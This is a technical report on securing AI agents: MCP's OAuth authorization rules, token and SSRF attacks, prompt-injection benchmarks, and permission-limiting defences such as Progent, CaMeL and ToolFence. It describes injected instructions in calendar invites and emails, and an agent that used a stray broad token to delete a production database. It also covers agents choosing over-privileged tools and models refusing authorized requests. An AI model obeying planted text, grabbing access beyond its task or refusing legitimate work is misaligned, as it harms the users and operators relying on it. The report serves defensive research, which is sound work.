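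Such approvals suit rare actions that are hard to reverse, like deleting a volume, removing backups, issuing credentials or making payments. Asking people to approve routine actions too makes them less careful with the serious ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber cites from earlier Anthropic data. A high rate does not prove inattention, since most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

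Anthropic's test with paid testers is better evidence because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses by default in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test (89%) and let 116 through.

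Hyrax also notes that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they want a different feature. Reviewing a plan probably would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent ran into the credential problem only after it had started work.

Asking a developer to confirm just before the deletion might have failed too. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't show that it held the live database. A developer who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Railway tracks which service uses each volume, so it is better placed than Cursor to tell the person in plain words what they are about to delete.

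Limited tokens and delayed deletion do not depend on anyone paying attention. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the request even if a tired developer had approved it. A 48-hour delay would not have blocked the deletion, but Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and could have reversed it.

However, the delay applies only when a volume is deleted. An agent connected to the database can still delete every row in a table without deleting the volume. For that case, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives changes so that a customer can restore the database as it was just before the mistake. Customers have to turn it on in advance, because it cannot restore the database to a point before its first backup.

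## The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules

The token that PocketOS's agent found was valid for the company's whole Railway account. A narrower token helps only if someone issues it and the service that receives it enforces its limits. The MCP specification now describes how to issue and enforce such tokens for agents that call tools through the protocol. The first release, Model Context Protocol (2024), left out authentication and authorization and let clients and servers agree on any scheme.

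The protocol's maintainers have revised the specification four times since then, in March, June and November 2025 and on 28 July 2026. They were repairing a standard that many companies already used. By the latest revision, MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers, had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

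### A calendar that an agent can read but not use to send invitations

MCP's rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing their password. The MCP client is the part of the agent's program that connects to MCP servers. The authorization server is another program, which signs users in and issues access tokens.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a free hour on Thursday, and the agent reaches the company's calendar through an MCP server. The scopes, `calendar:read` and `calendar:invite`, are invented, but the steps follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

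1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and replies with the scope it needs, `calendar:read`, and the address of a document about itself.
2. The client fetches that document, which names the authorization server. It then fetches the authorization server's own description to learn where to send the user.
3. The client opens the sign-in page in the employee's browser. It asks only for `calendar:read` and names the calendar server as the token's audience, which is the service that may accept the token.
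4. The employee signs in and approves. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser.
5. The client trades the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret whose fingerprint it sent in step 3, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it. This safeguard is called PKCE.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it is the token's audience and that the scope covers the operation. It then returns Thursday's events.
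7. The model requests the tool that sends invitations. The MCP server refuses, because the token lacks `calendar:invite`, and names the missing scope.

The refusal in step 7 does not depend on what the model has read. An attacker who planted instructions in a calendar entry could make the model request an invitation but could not add a scope to the token.

However, the refusal may not be final, because the specification recommends that a client acting for a user respond by requesting the missing scope, a process called step-up authorization. The employee then sees another consent page and may notice an invitation they never asked for, though people often approve such requests without much thought. If the employee approves, the client requests a token with the old scopes as well as the new one. This avoids repeated prompts, but the agent's permissions grow with use, and the step-up process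 does not remove a scope when the task that needed it ends.

The first token can also be too broad. If the server does not name a scope in step 1, the client requests every scope listed in the server's document. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If the calendar server's developers did this, the agent would request permission to send invitations before anyone needed it.

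### What each revision changed

| Revision | New requirements | Left open or only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None on authorization | Any scheme, or none |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, PKCE and validation of tokens | No explicit check of a token's audience |
| June 2025 | Clients name the audience; servers reject tokens issued for other services and never pass a client's token on | No procedure for requesting more scopes later |
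| November 2025 | Clients refuse authorization servers that do not advertise PKCE | Narrow first requests and step-up authorization |
| July 2026 | Clients check the authorization server's name if a response includes it, and never reuse credentials at another one | Including that name in the response |

Authorization has been optional in every revision of the protocol, so the requirements since March 2025 apply only to servers that use it. Under the specification, servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages directly with the client should not follow the OAuth procedure. They take credentials from their environment instead, so a developer can still give such a server a long-lived key with far too much access.

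The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 revision introduced OAuth but included no instruction for servers to check a token's audience. A malicious MCP server that received an employee's token could therefore try to use it to access the company's file store, which might accept it if both services trusted the same authorization server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this kind of confusion the most common exploit in production. The June 2025 revision addressed the problem by requiring servers to check the audience.

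The June revision also addressed an attack on MCP servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared client identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may store the approval in a cookie and skip its consent page. An attacker could then register a new client with the MCP server, send the user a link and receive an authorization code without the user approving the new client. The revision requires these servers to obtain the user's consent for each newly registered client.

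The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision added step-up authorization, so that an agent could start with few permissions. It also let a client identify itself with a web address where it publishes a description of itself, instead of registering with each authorization server.

The July 2026 revision adds a defense against mix-up attacks. In these attacks, an attacker runs one of the many authorization servers an MCP client may use, and tries to get the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. PKCE does not help, because the client sends its secret along with the code. The client now has to record which authorization server it is using and check that it matches the name in the response. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their name. If an honest server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client continues without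 the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

Other protections are only advice. *Security Best Practices*, a companion guide to the specification, recommends isolating local servers from the rest of the machine and showing users the full command before a client installs a local server. The guide uses "MUST" for some instructions, which makes it harder for developers to tell its advice from the specification's requirements.

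Changes to the specification also take time to reach working systems. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) noted in January that the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than the November version. None of these token checks protect the many MCP servers that require no login.

### Why a server should not pass tokens on

Suppose the calendar server has to look up free meeting rooms in a separate booking service. The easiest solution is to forward the employee's token, a practice called token passthrough. But the token's audience is the calendar server, so the booking service can accept it only by ignoring the audience. It would then also accept tokens issued for other services, and an attacker who stole a token from any of them could use it to book rooms.

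Passthrough also makes the logs misleading. The booking service may record a request as coming from the employee's client when the calendar server sent it, so investigators would find it hard to work out which program made a harmful request. A client could also use the same token to call the booking service directly and avoid any limits the calendar server imposes, such as a cap on requests per minute.

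Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids passthrough and requires a separate token for the second service. It does not prescribe how the server should get one. One method is token exchange, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 8693:

1. The calendar server presents the employee's token to the authorization server and asks for a token for the booking service, with a scope that covers only reading room availability.
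2. The authorization server checks that the calendar server may make this exchange, then issues a new token with the booking service as its audience.
3. The booking service checks the audience and scope as usual. The token can name both the employee and the calendar server acting for them, so the log can record both.

Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* recommends this method for calls to further services, with tokens that last minutes instead of hours and a log entry for every exchange.

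Token exchange works only if the authorization server can issue tokens that the second service accepts. For a calendar product from another company, the employee would usually have to approve a separate connection, and the MCP server would have to store the resulting token and match it to the right caller. The servers that reused one user's authorization for a different agent failed to do this matching.

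According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a request for explicit token-exchange support was still open in May, and companies were improvising solutions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July revision's changes, does not mention such support. The maintainers have therefore banned the insecure shortcut without standardising its replacement.

### Whose identity the agent uses

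The calendar agent acts with the employee's authority. A company could instead connect it through a service account that all users share, or give it its own identity.

| Identity | What limits the agent | What the service's log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account's rights, which are the same whoever is asking | The account, but not the user | One user can reach another's data through the agent |
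| The user's own identity | The user's rights, narrowed by the token's scope | The user, but not always that an agent acted | An injected instruction can use everything the user delegated |
| A separate identity for the agent | The rights the company gave that agent | The agent, but not always the user it served | If many users share the agent, it can use rights that some of them lack |

The shared account is usually the worst choice for an agent that handles several people's data, as the Supabase demonstration showed.

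Accessing the calendar under the user's identity works well because the calendar system already restricts which events each employee may see, so the developer doesn't have to write those rules again. This approach gives less protection when the user has broad rights, as the salespeople in the Agentforce attacks may have had.

A separate identity works well when an agent isn't acting for a particular person, as in the March 2025 revision's example of an agent checking a store's inventory. With a separate identity, the company can limit or disable the agent without affecting any employee's account. When an agent acts on a person's behalf, a token that names both the person and the agent is better, because the service can require both to have the necessary rights. Such a token takes more work to set up, since the authorization server and every service have to support it.

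MCP identifies a client by its published web address, but Dissanayaka explains that this address identifies the software and does not authenticate a particular running agent. Two agents built with the same product could present the same address, even if one sorts invoices and the other reads the chief executive's mail.

### Whether the specification sets security requirements

The version of the specification in force in June 2026 required servers to check a token's audience and reject tokens not issued for them, and required clients to use PKCE. Syed Anas Mohiuddin was therefore already wrong when he claimed that month that the specification contains no binding security requirements.

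Outside authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also requires servers to refuse web requests with an invalid `Origin` header, which identifies the website that a browser's request came from. This helps stop a malicious page from reaching an MCP server on the user's own machine.

A narrower version of Mohiuddin's complaint is justified. A server can conform to the specification without having any login, and his proposal would have added the missing rules on the addresses that tools fetch. He also recommended that servers refuse tool calls until the client had completed an opening exchange of messages, but this soon became outdated because the July revision removed that exchange.

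### Whether the new version shifts work to developers

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) objects to another part of the July revision. Earlier versions had sessions, which let a server link requests from the same client. The maintainers removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping cart, between calls now creates an identifier called a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument.

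The handle therefore appears in the conversation. Kale argues that an injected instruction could expose it to an attacker, who could then use it as a credential. According to Kale, the new version leaves it to developers to prevent this.

A stolen handle works as a credential only if the server accepts it as one. *Security Best Practices* tells developers never to allow this, and recommends storing each handle with the identity from the user's verified token so that the server can reject the handle when anyone else presents it. But this advice is in the companion guide, and every developer has to implement it, which supports Kale's conclusion about who does the work. The check also requires a verified user, so on a server without authorization, anyone who learns a handle may be able to use it.

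Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, is more favourable, saying that the July changes clarify established OAuth practice and let companies use the identity systems they already run. This does not contradict Kale, because Tabata discusses the authorization changes and Kale's main concern is the removal of sessions. The use of established OAuth practice will help companies less if none of their staff know OAuth.

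The security company Tigera accepts that the July changes fix real failures, but its *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists agent identity, delegation, audit and authorization of each request as problems the specification still leaves to its users. The specification partly covers the last of these, since a server that uses authorization must validate the token on every request, but it does not require anyone to check whether the request fits the task the user gave the agent.

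### How the discovery step can cause SSRF

In step 2 of the calendar example, the client fetches an address that the MCP server supplied, before it has any reason to trust that server. Felix Billières, a penetration tester who writes as Elliot Belt, showed in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* that a malicious server can use this step to make the client send a request to an internal address.

Billières's malicious test server only refused the connection and named an address on another port of the same machine. A client built with MCP's official Python SDK then sent a request to that port, although he had configured it to contact only the test server. The SDK checked whether the document at that address belonged to the server, but only after fetching it. He found the same problem in the TypeScript SDK. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking, and he published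 before a public fix was available.

The attacker normally cannot see the response. They also control only the address, so Azure's metadata service and Amazon's IMDSv2 would not return credentials. The danger is greatest for a vendor that hosts agents and lets customers add their own MCP servers, because the client then runs inside the vendor's network, as Copilot Studio's web request tool did.

The flaw comes partly from the specification, although Billières calls it a bug in the SDKs. Billières writes that the specification requires the document to be on the same host as the MCP server, but the discovery rules of November 2025 and July 2026 contain no such requirement. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) tells clients to use the address the server supplies, and the check it requires on the authorization server's name also comes after a fetch.

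His proposed fix is to fetch the document only if its address has the same host and port as the MCP server. This would stop the request in his test, but his claim that it blocks every variant is too strong. A malicious server could host the document itself and name an internal machine as its authorization server. The client cannot require the authorization server to share the MCP server's host, because MCP allows the two to be separate.

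Clients therefore need the same address checks as fetch tools, or a network that blocks internal destinations. *Security Best Practices* now describes this attack and recommends both. It also recommends requiring encrypted connections, which would block requests to the usual cloud metadata address because services there use unencrypted HTTP.

The November 2025 revision created a similar problem for authorization servers. It made it easier for unknown clients to connect by letting them identify themselves with a web address, which the authorization server then fetches. A malicious client could supply an internal address, so attackers have a new place to try SSRF. The specification says only that authorization servers should consider this risk.

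### What a correctly issued token still permits

Even if every client and server followed these rules, an agent that obeyed an injected instruction could still do anything its token allows. Calendars are exposed to this because outsiders can send invitations. An attacker could send the employee an invitation with instructions in its description, which the agent might read while looking for a free hour.

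With only `calendar:read`, an attacker could make the agent collect every appointment the employee can see, but would still need a way to get the data out, such as an email tool from a different MCP server. If the employee had also approved `calendar:invite`, the attacker could instead make the agent add the attacker's address to confidential meetings, and the calendar system would send out the details. Each request would have a valid token with the right audience and scope.

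SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* describes attacks in which every token is valid and no OAuth check fails. Dissanayaka attributes the problem to when users give consent. They approve access once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls they did not anticipate.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted text triggers actions under the user's authority. They argue that the system should decide separately whether to allow each tool call, based on who delegated the authority and where the text that prompted the call came from. An MCP token can help establish only who delegated the authority. The calendar server receives a tool name, some arguments and a token, none of which shows whether the invitation was requested by the employee or by a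 stranger's text.

Short-lived tokens and narrow scopes still reduce the harm. But an agent that arranges meetings needs `calendar:invite`, and that scope does not limit whom the agent may invite. To prevent the leak, the company would also have to check the arguments of each call, for example by allowing invitations only to addresses at its own domain.

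## Tests of two defences: resistant models and narrower permissions

The company that runs the calendar agent has two further defences, both of which researchers have tested. It can choose a model that rarely obeys instructions planted in an invitation, or it can restrict the agent's tool calls so tightly that obeying such instructions does little harm. The best models now resist most planted instructions, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so choosing a better model can reduce the failure rate but not eliminate it. Limits on tools and their arguments stopped nearly all the standard attacks in several experiments, though some of these limits also prevented a good deal of useful work.

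### How often current models obey injected instructions

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures how often attacks succeed against 22 models doing office work. The company took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker may want to steal data, plant ransomware or tamper with a system. PromptArmor scores the runs with deterministic checks rather than another model.

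| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% each | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Newer models usually resisted attacks better. The share of attacks that succeeded dropped from 33.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Attacks on Grok 4.7 succeeded 33.3% of the time, far less often than those on Grok 4.5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the earlier Kimi K3, for which the rate was 31.4%. A company therefore cannot assume that an upgrade makes its agent safer.

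The published percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, probably 42 test cases run five times each. If that total is right, five attacks succeeded against one of Google's two models and nine against the other, so their order could easily change in another test.

PromptArmor sells security services and advertises how often its attacks succeed against leading models. It built the test from attacks it already considered effective, so the rates do not show how often an average attacker would succeed. The rates also cover only the models, all running at medium reasoning effort. A company's own URL filter or narrow access token might stop an attack that succeeds against the model.

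The test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code looks much better, with no successful attacks in 720 attempts. Both results can be right because the attacks, the tasks and the program around the model all differed. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is larger than that because many of the attempts shared a scenario.

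A resistant model can also fail because of the software that runs it. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) achieved all 13 of their attack goals on each of six coding-agent programs by exploiting weaknesses in the programs themselves.

### Why fixed attacks give lower rates

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks. This makes models easy to compare, but developers can train a model against the list, and old attack wordings may already be in its training data. A real attacker can watch an attempt fail, change the wording and try again. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) used an adaptive method of this kind to study 14 models.

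In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested Alibaba's model Qwen3-max on two benchmarks, first without a defence and then with their own, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. The first benchmark, AgentDojo, used six standard attack templates. In the second, AgentLAB, an automated attacker had refined each attack over many rounds and spread it across several records that the agent would read during a long task.

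| Attacks | Success without a defence | Success against ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, standard templates | 21.2% | 0% |
| AgentLAB, refined long attacks | 76.3% | 29.4% |

The benchmarks also have different tasks, and AgentLAB's attacks take more steps, so refinement explains only part of the gap. But AgentLAB's attacker finished refining its attacks before the test, and an attacker who could practise against ToolFence itself might do better than 29.4%. A rate of 0% on standard templates is therefore good evidence that a defence stops those templates, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

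### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
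| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.4% | 21.6% | 91.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can submit a public sales form 100 times with little effort, although a company that watches its logs may notice. Even a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would not be safe enough as the only protection for a table of access tokens.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% could mean that one attack worked in all five of its runs, or that five different attacks each worked once. In the first case, an attacker who knew the working attack would need only one attempt, and repeating any of the others would not help. In the second case, repeating an attack would improve the chance of success. The average is the same in both cases, so buyers should ask for the results of each attack as well.

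### Models that refuse legitimate requests

A model could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. *SudoBench* (2026) tests for this with pairs of requests, one authorized and the other not. To pass, a model has to carry out the authorized request and refuse the other.

Without information about authorization, the two requests in a pair look identical to the model. Models carried out both in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. In the pairs that tested indirect prompt injection, adding labels that showed where each instruction came from raised the average pass rate across ten models from 6.2% to 49.6%. With the labels, models correctly refused 91.2% of the unauthorized requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorized ones.

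Six of the ten models scored lower on these pairs, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when given every kind of authorization information at once than when given the source labels alone. Some misread the list of permitted actions and claimed that an authorization was missing. Labels are worth having, but these results are a reason to let ordinary code decide whenever a rule can express the decision.

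### Progent: rules for tools and arguments

AgentDojo, published in 2024, simulates an agent that handles banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Tests of permission limits commonly use it with GPT-4o, a model from the same year. Current models follow injected instructions less often, so GPT-4o's rates without a defence are now mainly of historical interest, and the change that each limit produces is more informative.

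Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a program between the agent and its tools. The program holds a policy, a list of rules that state which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Their example works as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to do the tasks in a particular email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
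2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The policy model proposes rules for three more tools. This widens the policy, so it requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model now restricts Slack messages to that name. This narrows the policy and takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

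An attacker might also mislead the policy model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect without approval only if the old one already allowed every call that the new one allows.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

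In the AgentDojo test, the researchers simulated a careless user who approves every wider policy, so the approval step gave no protection. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore shows that AgentDojo's attacks seldom misled the policy model, but it does not test the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates widened the policy, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

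Progent also helped agents that were already resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent's model, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. A company can therefore combine a resistant model with narrower permissions, which still block most of the attacks that get past the model.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

In Progent, the policy model reads text that an attacker may have written. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that decides what to do.

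1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, finds Bob's address and sends the email.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts whatever the program needs. It has no tools, so an instruction in the notes cannot make it act.
3. A special interpreter runs the program. It attaches tags to each piece of data that record where the data came from and who may read it.
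4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the tags. If Bob is not entitled to read the notes, it blocks the call.

Planted text can still corrupt a value, for instance by giving a false address for Bob, but it cannot add a step to the program. The interpreter can reject the false value based on the tags.

Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with four models, and no attack succeeded. But Qwen3-max completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.3% without a defence. On 200 test cases, the average time per task rose almost 13-fold, from 6.3 seconds to 81.7, because CaMeL calls models repeatedly to write and run its programs. These measurements come from researchers promoting a rival system. CaMeL's planning model was also no stronger than the agent it replaced, so a stronger planner might complete more tasks.

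Some loss probably comes from the design. In Progent's example, the agent learns what to do only by reading Alice's email, so a planner that sees only the request cannot know which steps to write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. The paper still describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that cannot retrain a model and need strict control over untrusted data.

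### AgenTRIM: fewer tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use at each step. Before deployment, the system finds the agent's tools by reading and running the agent's code. It labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. During deployment, the agent can use all the low-risk tools freely. When it requests a high-risk tool, it gets only that tool, and a separate model checks the call using a short summary of the task's progress.

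With GPT-4o, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 24.3% to 2.3% across 629 attacked versions of 97 tasks. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. The agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

AgenTRIM's gain in completed tasks seems to come largely from its running summary rather than from removing tools. GPT-4o often called the same tool repeatedly without making progress, and the summary helped it move on. When Betser and colleagues removed the summary, the agent completed far fewer tasks. A developer could add such a summary without restricting any permissions.

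Most of the remaining successful attacks came from an instruction in the Slack tasks that told the agent to visit a web address. It worked about half the time. AgenTRIM allowed the visit because it counted fetching a page as reading, but the request itself can carry data out, as in ForcedLeak. A company can label such tools high-risk. In the researchers' tests, however, labelling every tool high-risk made the agent much less useful, and labelling every tool low-risk let many more attacks through.

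The attack success rates of 2.3% for AgenTRIM and 1.0% for Progent do not show which defence is better. Without a defence, 24.3% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded in one study and 39.9% in the other, and Betser and colleagues cite other studies with rates of 17% and 51%. The studies used different model versions and setups, so only systems tested side by side can be ranked.

### An allowed tool with an attacker's argument

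Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill. The agent needs its payment tool for this, so a limit on tools has to allow it. An attacker's message then causes the agent to pay the $100 into another account. The limit on tools doesn't stop this payment, because only the recipient is wrong.

ToolFence deals with this by recording where each sensitive argument may come from. A model reads the user's request and the reviewed tool descriptions, but no outside content, and writes a permission for one payment of $100 to the recipient named in that bill. Ordinary code checks each call against the permission. A payment to a recipient taken from any other message fails the check. A second identical payment also fails, because the permission covers only one.

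Li and colleagues tested 85 AgentDojo attacks that misused an allowed tool in this way and 524 that called a different tool. Filtering by tool name stopped many of the attacks that called a different tool but was noticeably weaker against those that misused an allowed one. ToolFence stopped all the attacks with each of the four models tested: GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-max, Gemma-3-27B and Llama3.3-70B.

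In a second experiment, the researchers ran ToolFence with Llama3.3-70B on ASB, with and without its check on where arguments came from. Removing the check raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks the agent completed under attack hardly changed, from 44.3% to 45.0%. The check therefore prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

They also collected 285 unauthorized tool calls and added one kind of check at a time:

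| Checks in force | Unauthorized calls let through |
|---|---|
| The tool | 254 of 285 (89.1%) |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 231 (81.1%) |
| Those, plus the stage of the task | 118 (41.4%) |
| Those, plus the number of uses | 5 (1.8%) |

These checks blocked none of the 227 legitimate calls. The table shows that each check catches something the others miss, but not how important each one is in practice. The researchers deliberately added calls made at the wrong stage and calls that repeated a used permission, so the large drops in the last two rows partly reflect how many of these calls they added.

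The five remaining failures all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence correctly traced the number to the user and allowed the payment. No check on the source of a value can catch this, because the user had already believed the attacker. A bank might catch it by comparing the account holder's name with the landlord's.

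### Whether agents choose stronger tools than they need

A developer may give an agent a narrow tool and a broad one and let the model choose. For example, an agent asked about today's meetings could use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that searches the calendar, email and files. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this choice with 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task.

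The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

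Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This makes the PocketOS agent's use of a stronger token after a credential error seem less unusual, although the comparison is imperfect because that token was in an unrelated file, whereas GPT-5.2 was offered the broad tools.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) found the same tendency in a much smaller test. In four of ten runs, an agent based on GPT-5.1 used a tool that can run any command when its file tools would have been enough. In another scenario, it followed instructions planted in a code repository in nine of ten runs. Ten runs per scenario are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

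Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its unnecessary use of broad tools. After such training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B became far less willing to do harmful tasks, but its rate of unnecessary broad tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models in the prompt to prefer narrow tools reduced the rate, but less so once those tools had returned errors. Training models specifically on choosing between narrow and broad tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% while leaving its scores on general tests almost unchanged.

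A rate of 27% is still high for a tool that could expose every employee's files. If the narrow tools can do the job, the developer can leave out the broad ones so that the model cannot wrongly choose them. Training matters more for agents that sometimes need a broad tool.

### What narrower permissions cost

Developers often object that narrow permissions make an agent less useful. In the experiments, they reduced usefulness much more in some designs than in others. The table compares three defences that Li and colleagues tested on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max. The tool filter uses a model to identify which tools the task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts.

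| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |

The tool filter and CaMeL both set the agent's permissions before it sees any data, and the agent completed many fewer tasks with either one. ToolFence reduced task completion by only two percentage points. It raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, a delay few people would object to when making a payment.

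The limits were flexible because the agent could request a permission that the first set of rules had left out, and a separate model reviewed each request. When the researchers removed this feature on ASB, the share of tasks Llama3.3-70B completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it achieved with no defence. The objection is therefore correct about rigid limits but weak against limits that match the task closely and can change with it.

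It also leaves out disruption to the user's tasks, which an agent may never finish if it follows an attacker's instructions instead. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-max completed 55.2% of its tasks under attack without a defence and 62.1% with ToolFence.

These are simulated tasks, and company security rules restrict much more than tool calls. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict controls, including limited credentials, restricted network access and read-only files. The effects on performance and cost varied by model. A company should test its chosen model under its own restrictions, because the best model with full access may not be the best under those restrictions.

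Surapani and colleagues argue that such tests should measure the legitimate actions a defence blocks, the work it creates for users and the delay it adds, as well as the attacks it stops. They also point out that, besides limiting tools and arguments, a system can restrict how much data a tool returns to the model and prevent an agent from passing all its powers to a helper agent. Restricting the returned data would have helped against the Agentforce attacks.

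### Who writes the rules

Hand-written rules gave the best results in Progent's tests. On ASB, they reduced attack success to zero, compared with 3.9% for rules generated by a model. However, the people who wrote them could use their knowledge of which tools were trustworthy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing such policies by hand is error-prone, and that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete. Hand-written rules suit an agent with a stable job, such as answering questions about orders, but nobody can write them in advance for every request an employee might make to a general office assistant.

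*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called AuthBench, in which leading models had to set an agent's permissions before it started work. The models withheld access that the task required and also granted access that it did not. Missing access is easy to notice because the agent gets stuck, but unnecessary access may stay hidden until an attacker uses it.

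What the model has read when it writes a rule also matters. ToolFence's first rules come from the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions, so text in an email cannot influence them. Progent's policy model reads the results of tool calls, and the *Cryptography* paper warns that an attacker's text in those results could lead the model to loosen the limits. Progent's solver detects any loosening but cannot judge whether the task justifies it. A person or another model has to decide, and people tire of approving requests.

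A model in that role can also be misled. In AgentLAB's long attacks, the attacker spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, and ToolFence's reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. This helps explain why 29.4% of those attacks succeeded even though the code correctly enforced the permissions on every call.

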